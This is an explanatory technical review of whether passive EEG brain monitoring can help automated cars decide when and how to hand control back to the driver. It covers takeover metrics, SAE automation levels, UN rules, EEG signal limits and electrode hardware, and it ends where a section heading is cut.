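# Using passive EEG measurement to time the handover of control in automated driving

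## How control passes from car to driver, and what EEG records

In conditional automation, which engineers call Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as on a motorway in dry weather. The person behind the wheel may do something else but must take over when the car issues a request. This handover is the system's weak point, because the request may come when the person is typing, daydreaming or half asleep. Some researchers have therefore proposed recording the driver's brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. The car would then choose when and how to issue the request based on what the recording shows about the driver's attention, workload or sleepiness.

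### A handover at 100 km/h

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while its driver types on a tablet. A broken-down vehicle blocks the lane 278 metres ahead, which is 10 seconds away at this speed. The automation can hold its lane but cannot steer round the obstacle, so the car issues a takeover request, the signal to resume control. This consists of a symbol in the instrument cluster, a chime and perhaps a vibration. The time budget, here 10 seconds, runs from the request to the moment when the car reaches the hazard or the automation can no longer drive.

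The driver has to notice the chime and recognise it as a request while still thinking about a half-finished email. The driver then looks up and takes longer to work out that the vehicle ahead is standing still, that it is in this lane, and whether the next lane is free. Researchers call the resulting understanding situation awareness. The driver then chooses between braking and changing lane, puts down the tablet, and moves both hands to the wheel and the right foot to the brake before starting the manoeuvre. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* lists nearly the same steps and places them all before the driver's first action. In practice they overlap. The driver's hands can be on the wheel while the driver is still working out what is wrong, which is why *When Context Dominates* (2026) treats a takeover as a cognitive and physical process rather than a single instant.

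Researchers disagree on when to stop timing a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found two definitions of "the start of manual driving". Some studies use the first sign that the driver is physically re-engaging, such as a hand on the wheel or a press of a button. Others use the first deliberate control input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% down. The reviewers chose the deliberate input as the end of takeover time. One reason was that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into place hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The variation is mostly in how long drivers take to understand the situation and decide what to do, which EEG might help to measure. A study that stops timing when the driver's hands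 reach the wheel will miss much of that variation.

The handover continues after the driver makes a deliberate input. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* adds a stabilisation time, which lasts until the driver has brought the car's sideways acceleration and rotation back within normal limits.

Liang and colleagues take their figure for average takeover time, 2.72 seconds, from an earlier analysis of 520 takeovers in the literature. In that time the car in the example covers 76 metres and has 202 left. Firm braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 77 metres, so the average driver stops with plenty of room. But the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the distributions are skewed to the right, with most drivers quick and a minority very slow. If the car holds its speed, a driver who first responds more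 than about 7.2 seconds after the request can no longer stop in time at that rate of braking. The case for measuring the driver rests on this slow minority, because a fixed time budget that suits the average driver can be too short for them.

The driver's state is only one source of the spread. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which the review tabulates, young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added between 0.14 and 0.38 seconds, depending on the traffic. Traffic density, which EEG does not measure directly, therefore made a larger difference than the call.

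Takeover times also differ between laboratory and road. Reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, gave an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues treat this as a difference between real cars and driving simulators. It may owe as much to the drivers, since manufacturers' test drivers have the job of watching the road, unlike a driver using a tablet.

### Why Level 3 is the hard case

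The levels come from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE, an international association of engineers. They apply to whichever driving feature is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip.

| Level | SAE's name | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive, with help on either steering or speed |
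| 2 | Partial driving automation | Supervise constantly, with help on both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Take over on request; no need to watch the road |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing for safety's sake, within the feature's set conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, on any road a human could manage |

A level describes the role the design gives to the person, whatever the person does. Someone who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control is negligent but still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, offers a test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

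By that test, a Level 2 driver is driving. The driver must notice a problem and act at once, even if the car gives no request or warning. A system that nearly always works can lead people to stop supervising it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rules for Level 2 systems, acknowledges this risk of over-reliance. It requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement through the hands, the eyes or both, but states that such monitoring cannot yet directly assess cognitive disengagement. A driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. At Level 2, EEG would therefore be used to detect lapses of attention in a driver who should be supervising the car.

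At Level 3 the driver is allowed to stop watching the road, so there is no need to detect that they have done so. The standard calls this person the "fallback-ready user", who, according to Simmons Wavelength's table of the roles, must be "receptive to a request to intervene" and respond in a timely manner. It is therefore more useful to measure how long they will take to resume control. This matters less at Level 4, because the car can reach a safe stop without help and a slow response is only an inconvenience.

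Rules for Level 3 already fix parts of the handover. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a divider and without pedestrians or cyclists. When the system issues a takeover request, on-board displays showing anything unrelated to driving must switch off, though this requirement doesn't cover a driver's own tablet. Within 4 seconds the warning must escalate and include a vibration or similar cue that the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to a stop. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, so the rules allow a handover at 100 km/h.

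Few drivers in Europe will encounter a Level 3 system soon. Mercedes-Benz used to offer Level 3 in Germany on the S-Class and the EQS, but the revised S-Class no longer has it, and BMW dropped its system when it updated the 7 Series, as Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026) reported in November. BMW blames weak demand and is continuing development, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). China, by contrast, granted its first conditional approvals in December 2025 and is working on a second batch, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). The Chinese portal 中华网's *L3自动驾驶第二批准入试点进行中* (2026) names the two approved makers as Changan and BAIC. BYD has a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD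 secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), but the permit does not cover sales.

### What EEG picks up

An EEG electrode measures the voltage between one spot on the scalp and a reference electrode elsewhere on the head. Most of that voltage comes from currents at the synapses of nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A single cell contributes too little to detect, so the signal appears only when many thousands of neighbouring cells, lying in parallel, are active together. The skull and scalp weaken and spread the signal, so each electrode records a mixture from a broad patch of cortex, typically some tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). This mixture carries coarse information about how the cortex is working, but not details such as whether the driver is composing an email. Researchers extract this information mainly in two ways.

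Band power is the strength of the signal within a range of frequencies. Software takes a stretch of recording, separates it into its component frequencies and adds up the power between a lower limit f₁ and an upper limit f₂:

$$P = \int_{f_1}^{f_2} S(f)\,df$$

Here S(f) is the power at each frequency f. The ranges that matter most for driving are theta (about 4–8 Hz, or cycles per second), alpha (8–13 Hz) and beta (13–30 Hz). Alpha over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, is generally stronger when a person is relaxed than when they are busy with a demanding task. *Evaluation of a Dry EEG System for Application of Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Zander, Andreessen and colleagues, 2017) identifies it as a signal of special interest for automated driving because it helps to distinguish these two states.

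The other way is to look for the brain's response to a single event, which researchers call an event-related potential. In the classic demonstration, the oddball task, a person watches a series of identical stimuli occasionally interrupted by a different one. After the rare stimulus, the EEG typically shows a negative deflection at around 200 milliseconds, the N200, and a positive one from around 300 milliseconds, the P300. In a car, such a response might show whether a warning has registered with the driver before they move.

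The response is hard to detect because it is smaller than the background activity. For example, the response might measure 5 microvolts and the background 20. In the laboratory, researchers average over many repetitions, which divides unrelated background activity by the square root of their number. After 40 rare stimuli, the background is down to about 3 microvolts and the response stands out. A handover has only one takeover request, so detection depends instead on a classifier, a program trained to recognize the typical pattern across several electrodes and time points, which will make mistakes.

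The raw EEG signal follows brain activity within milliseconds, and amplifiers sample it hundreds of times a second, but estimating a mental state from band power takes longer because band power must be calculated over a stretch of signal. A window of T seconds cannot separate frequencies closer together than 1/T, so a 2-second window has a resolution of 0.5 Hz and contains only eight cycles of a 4 Hz theta wave. Estimates from such a short window also fluctuate a good deal, and averaging over a longer period steadies them but adds delay. In two seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres, and most of an average takeover time has passed. An estimate of the driver's state is therefore useful for timing the handover only if the car already has it when the hazard appears.

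Noise is the other constraint, because much of what the electrodes pick up is artefact, meaning signal from muscles, eyes, movement or equipment. A blink can produce a swing of 100 microvolts or more at the forehead, several times the size of the brain's own signal, and the jaw and neck muscles add activity that overlaps the beta range. During a takeover the driver looks up, puts the tablet aside and reaches for the wheel, so the recording is likely to be at its worst in the seconds after the request.

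### Passive brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface translates brain activity into input for a machine in real time. The first ones served people with severe paralysis. In some, the user imagines moving a hand, and the computer treats the resulting change in the EEG as a command. In others, the user attends to one flashing letter among many, and the computer detects the brain's response to it. *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* calls these active and reactive interfaces, following a scheme by Thorsten Zander and Christian Kothe. In both, the user deliberately gives the machine a command.

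In a 2011 paper in the *Journal of Neural Engineering*, Zander and Kothe proposed combining this technology with cognitive monitoring, the real-time reading of a person's mental state. They called the result a passive brain-computer interface. It uses brain activity that the person produces without trying to control anything, and it gives the machine information about the person's intentions, emotional state or interpretation of a situation. The machine then adapts without a command from the person, who need not think about the interface.

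*Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* traces the idea, which is older than its name, to Pope and colleagues, who computed an index of engagement from users' brain activity and used it to switch a tracking task between person and machine. Kohlmorgen and colleagues later applied the approach to real driving. Their participants did a task that imitated interacting with the car's warning and information systems, and their system interrupted the task whenever it detected high mental workload.

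A passive interface monitors the driver and does not take steering commands. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals* puts the capacity of active interfaces, which do take commands, at under 25 bits a minute. In a 10-second time budget, that is about four bits, enough for one choice among sixteen options. Newer interfaces that use flickering targets are many times faster, but users must stare at the targets, which makes them unsuitable for a driver. A passive interface can work with a slow, rough signal because nobody is waiting for it to carry out a command. However, its errors are harder to catch. Someone spelling with an active interface can see a wrong letter and correct it, but a driver wrongly classed as alert can't notice the error until the request to take over comes too late.

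Zander's group applied the idea to the handover in 2017. They argued that people turn to other activities once a car drives itself, so they may miss a takeover request or be startled by it, and may then lose control of the car. They proposed fitting the notification to the driver's mental state. A fully attentive driver might respond quickly to a simple signal, while a sleeping driver might need careful waking well before the car leaves the motorway. They expected passive interfaces to detect fatigue, workload and relaxation, and held that these give "a good estimate" of whether the driver is ready to take over. They assumed this last link, as the experiment in the same paper involved no takeovers. It tested whether a headset with dry electrodes, which need no gel, could record usable signals in a parked car.

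The example of the sleeping driver also depends on the kind of handover. A motorway exit is on the map, so the car can start waking the driver minutes before reaching it. (Current UN rules would not let a Level 3 driver sleep, since they require the car to check that the driver is available.) The car can't request a handover for the broken-down vehicle, which is not on the map, until its sensors detect it. If they detect it 278 metres away, only 10 seconds remain, however accurately the car can read the driver's brain. The car could still use the reading to choose a stronger signal, or to start braking without waiting for the driver.

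## Choosing what the measurement has to predict

An EEG system that times the handover has to predict what researchers usually call readiness, the driver's ability at a given moment to take over safely within a given time budget. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so researchers measure what drivers do after a takeover request, or ask observers how ready a driver looks before one. The results often disagree. In the literature they reviewed, Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, but no accepted criterion among them. They warn that studies can reach opposite conclusions because researchers score takeovers differently.

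### A fast takeover that goes badly

In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 100 km/h with a broken-down vehicle 10 seconds ahead. Two drivers could hold that speed and change lane in different ways. A hasty driver wrenches the wheel one second after the chime and is in the next lane two seconds later, without checking the mirror, so a car coming up in that lane has to brake hard. A careful driver looks up, checks the mirror, lets the other car pass, starts to steer three seconds after the chime and takes four seconds to change lane.

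| Measure | Hasty driver | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 1 s | 3 s |
| Time budget left at the first input | 9 s | 7 s |
| Minimum time to collision with the broken-down vehicle | 7 s | 3 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration (3.5 m lane, smooth path) | about 5.5 m/s² | about 1.4 m/s² |
| Controllability rating from video (10 is worst) | 7 to 9 | 1 |

The hasty driver does better on the top three rows. Takeover time measures how soon a driver acts, not what the driver does. The same problem appeared in a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, where drivers with a 5-second budget first acted after 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds after 2.89. The slower group drove better, with lower accelerations, as Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*. A model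 based on the assumption that faster drivers are readier would wrongly rank the 5-second group above the 7-second group.

Another difficulty is that takeover time depends on the budget, as Gold's result indicates. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, tabulated in Liang and colleagues' review, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second one. If a car uses predicted takeover time to choose the budget, its choice will change the takeover time.

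Some studies measure speed but call it "quality". *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) scores takeover quality by the time budget remaining in one experiment and by reaction time in another. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) calls the remaining time the takeover buffer, which is a clearer name. When every driver has the same budget, ranking drivers by buffer gives the same order as ranking them by takeover time.

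Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their present speed and course. Its minimum during a takeover shows how close the driver came to the hazard. In the table, the hasty driver scores better on this measure because it covers only the vehicle ahead, not the one behind. Even for the vehicle ahead, a long minimum can result from abrupt braking, an objection that Liang and colleagues take from Radlmayr and colleagues. Researchers also disagree about where danger begins. Naujoks and colleagues list proposed thresholds from 1 to 4 seconds, so the careful driver's 3 seconds would be safe under some and critical under others. The measure cannot be used in some situations, and *Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance* (2020) records it as "not applicable" in those.

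Measures of steering and braking do detect the hasty driver's swerve. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) lists many of them, including acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), steering angle and deviation from the lane. These measures cannot show whether an abrupt action was necessary, and a driver who drifts smoothly into an occupied lane scores well. The rating also depends heavily on which measure a study uses. *DeepTake* (2020), a system for predicting takeovers, rates quality only by how far the car moves sideways. A shift of 3.5 to 7 metres, about one lane, counts as high quality, so both imagined drivers would get the highest rating, while a driver who braked safely to a stop without leaving the lane would get the lowest.

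### Asking people to judge

Because single measures fail in these ways, researchers have proposed composite scores. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) lists three, including the controllability rating developed by Naujoks and colleagues. Trained raters watch a video of the takeover and check for the most serious events first. A collision, a loss of control or leaving the road scores 10. Endangering anyone scores 7 to 9, a driving error such as a missing mirror check scores at least 4, and an imprecision such as taking the wheel with one hand scores at least 2. A faultless takeover scores 1.

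Naujoks and colleagues compared the ratings with driving data from 66 people who had 7 seconds to take over in a simulator. The ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with peak sideways acceleration, 0.33 with the time to the first firm braking, and −0.13 with the time to the first steering input, which was indistinguishable from zero. In that experiment, reaction times were at most weakly related to how safe trained raters judged a takeover to be. The raters agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.67 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though in 6 of the 66 cases their scores differed by more than three points.

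The rating covers the car and the situation as well as the driver. If the time budget is so short that the driver can only brake hard, raters still record a driving error. The rating suits a manufacturer who has to show that the whole system is safe, but for someone testing an EEG measure it adds variation unrelated to the driver's brain.

Observers can also rate the driver before any takeover request. For *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) recorded 11 drivers in a self-steering Tesla Model S on Californian freeways. Five raters watched clips and scored readiness to take over from 1 to 5 for every two seconds of video. Individual raters agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.58 after a correction for strict and lenient raters, but the average of all five was reliable, at 0.87. Such ratings are continuous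 and do not require staging a hazard on a real road.

However, Deo and Trivedi used the ratings as ground truth, not the drivers' takeover performance. Agreement among the raters shows that they share an idea of what a ready driver looks like, but that idea may be wrong. The raters saw the driver's posture and feet, so someone daydreaming with eyes forward and hands near the wheel would probably have scored well. The main reason for adding EEG to a camera is to detect states that don't show on video, and an EEG model trained to reproduce these ratings would learn to miss those states too.

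### The states behind a poor takeover

A bad score on any of these measures doesn't show why the takeover went wrong. One possible cause is overload, when a task such as typing takes up so much of the driver's capacity that little is left for the request. *When Context Dominates* uses Christopher Wickens's theory that tasks interfere most when they need the same resources. By this theory, reading should do more harm than listening, because driving also needs the eyes. Underload is the opposite of overload: the driver has so little to do that attention lapses. It often occurs with mind-wandering, in which attention turns to the driver's own thoughts. The two are distinct because underload comes from the situation, whereas a worried driver's mind can wander even in dense traffic.

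Sleepiness is a strong inclination to sleep, and it slows the senses and the muscles. Liang and colleagues distinguish it from fatigue, an exhaustion that follows hard mental work or long monotonous monitoring, because a driver can be fatigued without being sleepy. They also distinguish sleepiness from arousal, the nervous system's general level of activation. High arousal can hold off sleepiness for a while, but under stress it can lead to overreaction, which may be what happened to the hasty driver.

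A fall in mental workload can accompany either better or worse performance. When an EEG index shows that a driver's workload has just fallen, the driver may have finished writing a difficult message and have more capacity free for the road. But if the driver has been watching an empty motorway for 40 minutes, attention may have lapsed. A car that treated low workload as readiness might issue its takeover request during that lapse.

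Alertness does not guarantee readiness either. The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what is around, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A driver absorbed in a chess problem can be wide awake and quick to react without knowing that a lorry is alongside. That knowledge comes from looking at the road, and it goes out of date within seconds as the traffic moves. EEG might show that this driver is alert, but not whether they know about the lorry.

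These distinctions matter because each state needs a different remedy. An overloaded driver needs the task to stop, and a sleepy driver needs to be woken well before the handover. A driver who is alert but has not seen the road needs a few seconds to look around, even if the chime is louder.

### When the hazard matters more than the task

In *When Context Dominates*, published in July 2026, Shiva Azimi and colleagues at Villanova University tested how much the driver's task matters compared with the hazard. In a driving simulator, 38 licensed drivers with a mean age of 28 each took over six times, once for every combination of two hazards and three task conditions. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked unexpectedly into the road and stopped there or a crashed car blocking the left lane. Before the takeover request, the driver had no task, held a conversation, or did a 2-back task,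 which means listening to a series of items and responding when one matches the item two places earlier.

The researchers measured brain activity by functional near-infrared spectroscopy, not EEG. A pad on the forehead shines near-infrared light into the head, and detectors measure the light that returns, which varies with blood oxygen in the frontal cortex. Blood oxygen follows nerve activity with a delay of several seconds, so the method is much slower than EEG. A wristband recorded heartbeat and skin conductance, and the drivers rated their workload after each takeover.

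The main outcome was manoeuvre duration, measured from the driver's first control input until the car had stopped, changed lane or passed the hazard. Takeover time ends at that first input, so manoeuvre duration would not show whether a task delayed the driver's first response. The table gives the estimate when the hazard was a pedestrian and the driver had no task, then the change from that estimate when either the hazard or the task was different.

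| Outcome | Pedestrian, no task | Crashed car instead | Conversation added | 2-back added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of manoeuvre | 15.1 s | −6.5 s | −0.4 s | +0.1 s |
| Mean deceleration | 3.3 m/s² | −1.2 m/s² | +0.0 m/s² | +0.3 m/s² |
| Variation in deceleration | 2.1 m/s² | −0.9 m/s² | +0.3 m/s² | +0.2 m/s² |
| Separate braking actions | 1.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

All the changes in the crashed-car column are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but none of those in the task columns are. The tasks did alter some responses to the crashed car. Drivers in conversation varied their speed and braking less in response to it than the separate effects of hazard and task would predict, and drivers doing either task braked less in total.

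The hazard clearly made the larger difference, but the reason is less clear. The pedestrian always came earlier in the session, so practice may have shortened the later takeovers, as Azimi and colleagues acknowledge. Waiting for a pedestrian also takes longer than steering past a wreck, and a longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse. The experiment also does not show that tasks are harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the 2-back task on duration runs from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer, which is wide enough to include an effect as long as an average takeover time.

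The measures of the drivers' internal state did not change as expected. Drivers rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower with the 2-back task than with no task (2.7 against 3.9 for mental demand). They had about three fewer skin-conductance responses, from a baseline of 4.9, but the number per minute did not change, so the recorded periods may have been shorter. Heart-rate variability showed no significant effect in the main analysis. Compared with the pedestrian, no-task condition, frontal blood oxygen was lower when drivers were in conversation before the pedestrian appeared (p = 0.004) and when they did the 2-back task before the crashed car (p = 0.017), but not when they were in conversation before the crashed car or did the 2-back task before the pedestrian. The analysis treated the channels on one forehead as separate observations, which makes these differences look more certain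 than they are. Nine participants' brain recordings were unusable.

Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching the automation with nothing else to do is demanding, because the driver has to stay alert for a rare event. They also suggest that drivers neglected the tasks to watch the road. The data cannot separate these explanations, but either would make "no task" a poor baseline for an EEG measure of readiness.

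The central question for timing a handover from brain signals is whether these measures tracked how well people took over. Azimi and colleagues predicted that they would but report no test of that prediction. They compared averages between conditions, which cannot show whether a driver with lower frontal oxygen then drove worse.

### Situation awareness and spare capacity as predictors

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested that link for two other descriptions of the driver: situation awareness and spare capacity, which is the driver's perceived capability minus the perceived demand of the task. They estimated each from questionnaires and eye movements. In a simulator in Delft, 57 drivers each took over nine times, with a time budget of 7 seconds. The traffic had three densities and the n-back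 task had three levels. The experiment gave 466 usable takeovers.

The researchers first predicted each outcome from the driver's age, experience, driving style and similar characteristics. They then added situation awareness or spare capacity as a predictor and measured how much the typical prediction error (root-mean-square error) fell. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

| Outcome | Error reduction from situation awareness | Error reduction from spare capacity |
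|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9%* | 3% |
| Time to look at the road | 10%* | 1% |
| Takeover time | 6%* | 12%* |
| Largest steering angle | 3% | 10%* |
| Strongest acceleration | 1% | 14%* |
| Strongest braking | 3% | 13%* |
| Minimum time to collision | −1% | 3% |

Situation awareness helped predict drivers' quick first reactions, and spare capacity helped predict takeover time and how smoothly they controlled the car. Neither significantly improved the prediction of minimum time to collision. Spare capacity is closely related to mental workload, which researchers hope to estimate from EEG. These results give some reason to expect a good workload measure to help predict a late or jerky takeover, but little reason to expect it to predict a near miss with the vehicle ahead.

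Even that may be too optimistic, because the drivers answered the questionnaires after each takeover. Someone who has just braked in a panic is likely to report low capability, so the rating may partly describe the outcome it is supposed to predict. The eye-movement recordings also continued until the lane change was complete. Neither the ratings nor the complete recordings would be available when a car has to issue a request. Even with both, the typical error for takeover time was 1.12 seconds, in which a car travels 31 metres at 100 km/h.

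The same caution applies to *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), which used the same simulator design. Once the model included perceived spare capacity, adding 13 driver characteristics did not make it significantly more accurate. The paper concludes that monitoring a driver's cognitive state may be more useful than profiling the driver in detail. This favours passive measurement in principle, but a car would need to estimate spare capacity before the takeover, and the study surveyed drivers about it afterwards.

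### Stating the target

A researcher should settle three things before recording any EEG: the hazard, the time budget and the outcome that counts as failure. Readiness then becomes a probability that an experiment can check:

$$\text{readiness} = 1 - P(\text{failure} \mid \text{driver's state, hazard, time budget})$$

For the broken-down vehicle, the time budget is 10 seconds. Failure could be defined as a collision, leaving the road, forcing another driver to brake hard, or coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision with any vehicle, including one behind. By this definition, the hasty driver fails and the careful driver succeeds. The researcher has to choose the 1.5-second threshold before seeing the data, because a different threshold could reverse the result. The same driver may be ready for this hazard but not for a pedestrian 5 seconds ahead, and a single readiness score would hide that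 difference.

For a planned handover before a motorway exit, the measurement has to predict a different outcome. There is no obstacle, the driver may have several minutes to take over, and failure could mean that the driver is still not in control when the car reaches the exit. Sleepiness could cause that failure, while the few tenths of a second that a phone conversation adds to takeover time would make no difference.

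## Recording EEG from a driver in a car

Laboratories record EEG from people who sit still while a technician looks after the electrodes. Drivers of automated cars have to put the equipment on alone and may wear it for hours, during which they eat, turn round and lean on the headrest. Anyone choosing sensors for a car has to weigh signal quality against what drivers will tolerate, and the best compromise depends on what the recording has to measure.

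### Where the electrodes have to go

Each measure is strongest over a particular part of the head. Researchers name positions on the scalp by the 10–20 system, in which F stands for frontal, C for central, P for parietal and O for occipital (the back of the head). A z marks the midline, odd numbers the left side and even numbers the right.

| Measure | Sites that driving studies use | Small sensor that comes closest |
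|---|---|---|
| Alpha power | Pz, P4, O1, Oz | Headrest pad, or electrodes behind the ear |
| Theta and beta power | Fz | Forehead strip |
| Response to a single event | Cz, Pz | None, as these sites are near the top of the head |

On most people, hair covers all of these sites. A system that tracks growing sleepiness over half an hour might work with a few electrodes around the ear. A system that has to detect whether the driver has registered the chime would do better with a cap or a band over the top of the head.

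The reference electrode needs good contact too. It often sits on the mastoid, the bone behind the ear. If it works loose, every channel that depends on it goes bad.

### Gel or dry electrodes

To fit a gel cap, a technician fills each electrode holder with conductive gel and works the gel through the hair until the impedance falls. Impedance is the opposition to alternating current between electrode and skin. In *Synchronization-based fusion of EEG and eye blink signals for enhanced decoding accuracy*, researchers adjusted 30 electrodes until the impedances were below 10 kΩ and made sure the cables did not cross or move.

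High impedance does most harm when it differs between electrodes. The car's electrical system and other equipment put the same interference on the whole of the driver's body, and subtracting the reference should cancel it. If the two electrodes have different impedances, Z₁ and Z₂, part of the interference remains:

$$V_{\text{left over}} \approx V_{\text{interference}} \times \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{Z_{\text{amplifier}}}$$

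Suppose the interference is 10 millivolts, the electrodes differ in impedance by 100 kΩ and the amplifier's input impedance is 100 MΩ. The recording then contains 10 microvolts of interference, about half the size of the brain's background activity. Raising the input impedance reduces the recorded interference in proportion.

A difference of 100 kΩ is realistic for dry electrodes. *Technical system of electroencephalography-based brain–computer interface* (Yu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) cites a claw-shaped dry electrode made for hairy areas. Its impedance at 1 Hz was 19 kΩ on bare skin and 122 kΩ through hair.

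In the laboratory, dry electrodes can nevertheless come close to gel. Pan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Benchmarking of a Dry Electrode EEG Prototype*, recorded 19 students simultaneously with eight dry electrodes and a gel system, and found no significant difference in power in any frequency band. The comparison was not precise enough to show that the two are interchangeable. With eyes open, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in alpha power runs from 2.2 lower to 3.2 higher with the dry system, apparently in decibels, and researchers look for changes of one or two decibels in drivers. A constant offset would not matter if the software compares each driver with their own baseline, but one that drifted during the journey would. The sessions were short and the students sat still, so the experiment could not reveal such drift.

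Gel electrodes can only be used for a limited time because the gel dries out. To avoid this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Driver Fatigue Detection in Real Driving Environments*, built a semi-dry electrode that rewets itself. A sponge soaked in conductive liquid touches the scalp, and a degreased hair inside the electrode acts as a valve. When the sponge dries, the hair shrinks and pulls two magnets apart, which lets liquid flow down from a reservoir. When the sponge is wet again, the hair relaxes and the magnets close. In their comparison, this electrode had an impedance of 8.4 kΩ and allowed 16 hours of continuous use. A standard gel electrode had an impedance of 6.9 kΩ and allowed 2 hours, while a dry electrode had an impedance of 15.7 kΩ.

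Every type of electrode needs its contact checked. Before the drive, many amplifiers can pass a tiny alternating current through each electrode and calculate the impedance from the resulting voltage. Asking the driver to close their eyes for a few seconds while the car is parked tests the whole system, because alpha power should rise, as it did with both of Pan and colleagues' systems. During the drive, software can repeat the impedance measurement at a frequency outside the EEG bands. It can also flag a channel that goes flat, swings further than brain activity does, or stops resembling neighbouring channels.

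### The test in a parked car

In 2017, Zander and colleagues ran an early feasibility test of EEG in automated driving. They asked whether people could fit a headset themselves, whether the car's electrical noise would spoil the signal, whether the electrodes would stay in place and how long people could tolerate wearing them. Ten participants (mean age 28) wore a cap with 16 dry electrodes and did the same two tasks in a quiet room and in a parked 2003 Volkswagen Touran with its engine and air conditioning running.

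One task was a version of the oddball task, in which a bar on a screen turned like the hand of a clock but jumped irregularly in 40 of the 400 stimuli. In the other task, participants alternated between reading a word, whose letters appeared one by one amid visual noise, and relaxing for six seconds with their eyes open. A classifier then labeled each trial individually from the EEG. Two participants' recordings were lost because of software problems, so the results come from the other eight.

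| | Quiet room | Parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Error, irregular or standard jump | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Error, relaxed or engaged | 28.3% | 35.1% |
| Positive response (P300) to irregular jumps | 9.5 µV | 5.2 µV |

Zander and colleagues concluded that a passive interface would work equally reliably in both places. The numbers support something weaker. A program that answered "standard" every time would have been wrong on only 10% of the jumps, because only 10% were irregular. If the figures in the top row are plain error rates, the classifier did worse than that. (The researchers do not state whether they gave both kinds of jump equal weight, in which case guessing would be wrong half the time.)

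In the car, the classifier was wrong about one time in three when distinguishing relaxed from engaged states, compared with an error of 50% for guessing. The equivalence test allowed a difference of 16 percentage points between room and car, and the confidence interval ran from 1 point better in the car to 14 points worse. Zander and colleagues report that several participants did not manage to relax when told to, which may explain some of the error.

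Participants took just under two minutes to put the cap on themselves and about five to adjust the electrodes, roughly as long as the experimenter took. The system gave no impedance reading, so the experimenter judged the signals by eye and found them as good as those from an expert fitting. However, an experimenter had already chosen electrode tips of the right length for each head, which took quite some time.

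When people fitted the electrodes themselves, the electrodes sat an average of 13.8 mm from where the experimenter had put them. Head movements, including a look over the shoulder, then shifted them by a further 9.6 mm on average, arm movements by 7.6 mm and whole-body movements by 8.4 mm. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which scalp EEG hardly changed when an electrode moved by up to 10 mm. The average shift from head movements is just within that range, but its standard deviation was 9.1 mm, so some people's electrodes moved much further.

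These distances may be too large, because participants walked to another room for each measurement and the measuring stylus touched the body of the electrode, not its point of contact. The effect on the signal is unknown, as the cap was not connected to the amplifier during the movements.

The cap's clearest failure was comfort. The median comfort rating fell from 7.5 out of 10 after one hour to 3 after two. Seven of the ten participants complained of dents or chafe marks, and four complained of headaches. Drivers are most likely to get sleepy on long journeys, which is also when they would most want to take the cap off.

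The car never moved. Zander and colleagues write that a moving car would add vibration, jolts from uneven roads, forces in bends, sweat, and rubbing of the head against the headrest. An electric car's motor and power electronics might also produce different interference from a 2003 engine at idle.

### A cap against ten electrodes around the ear and forehead

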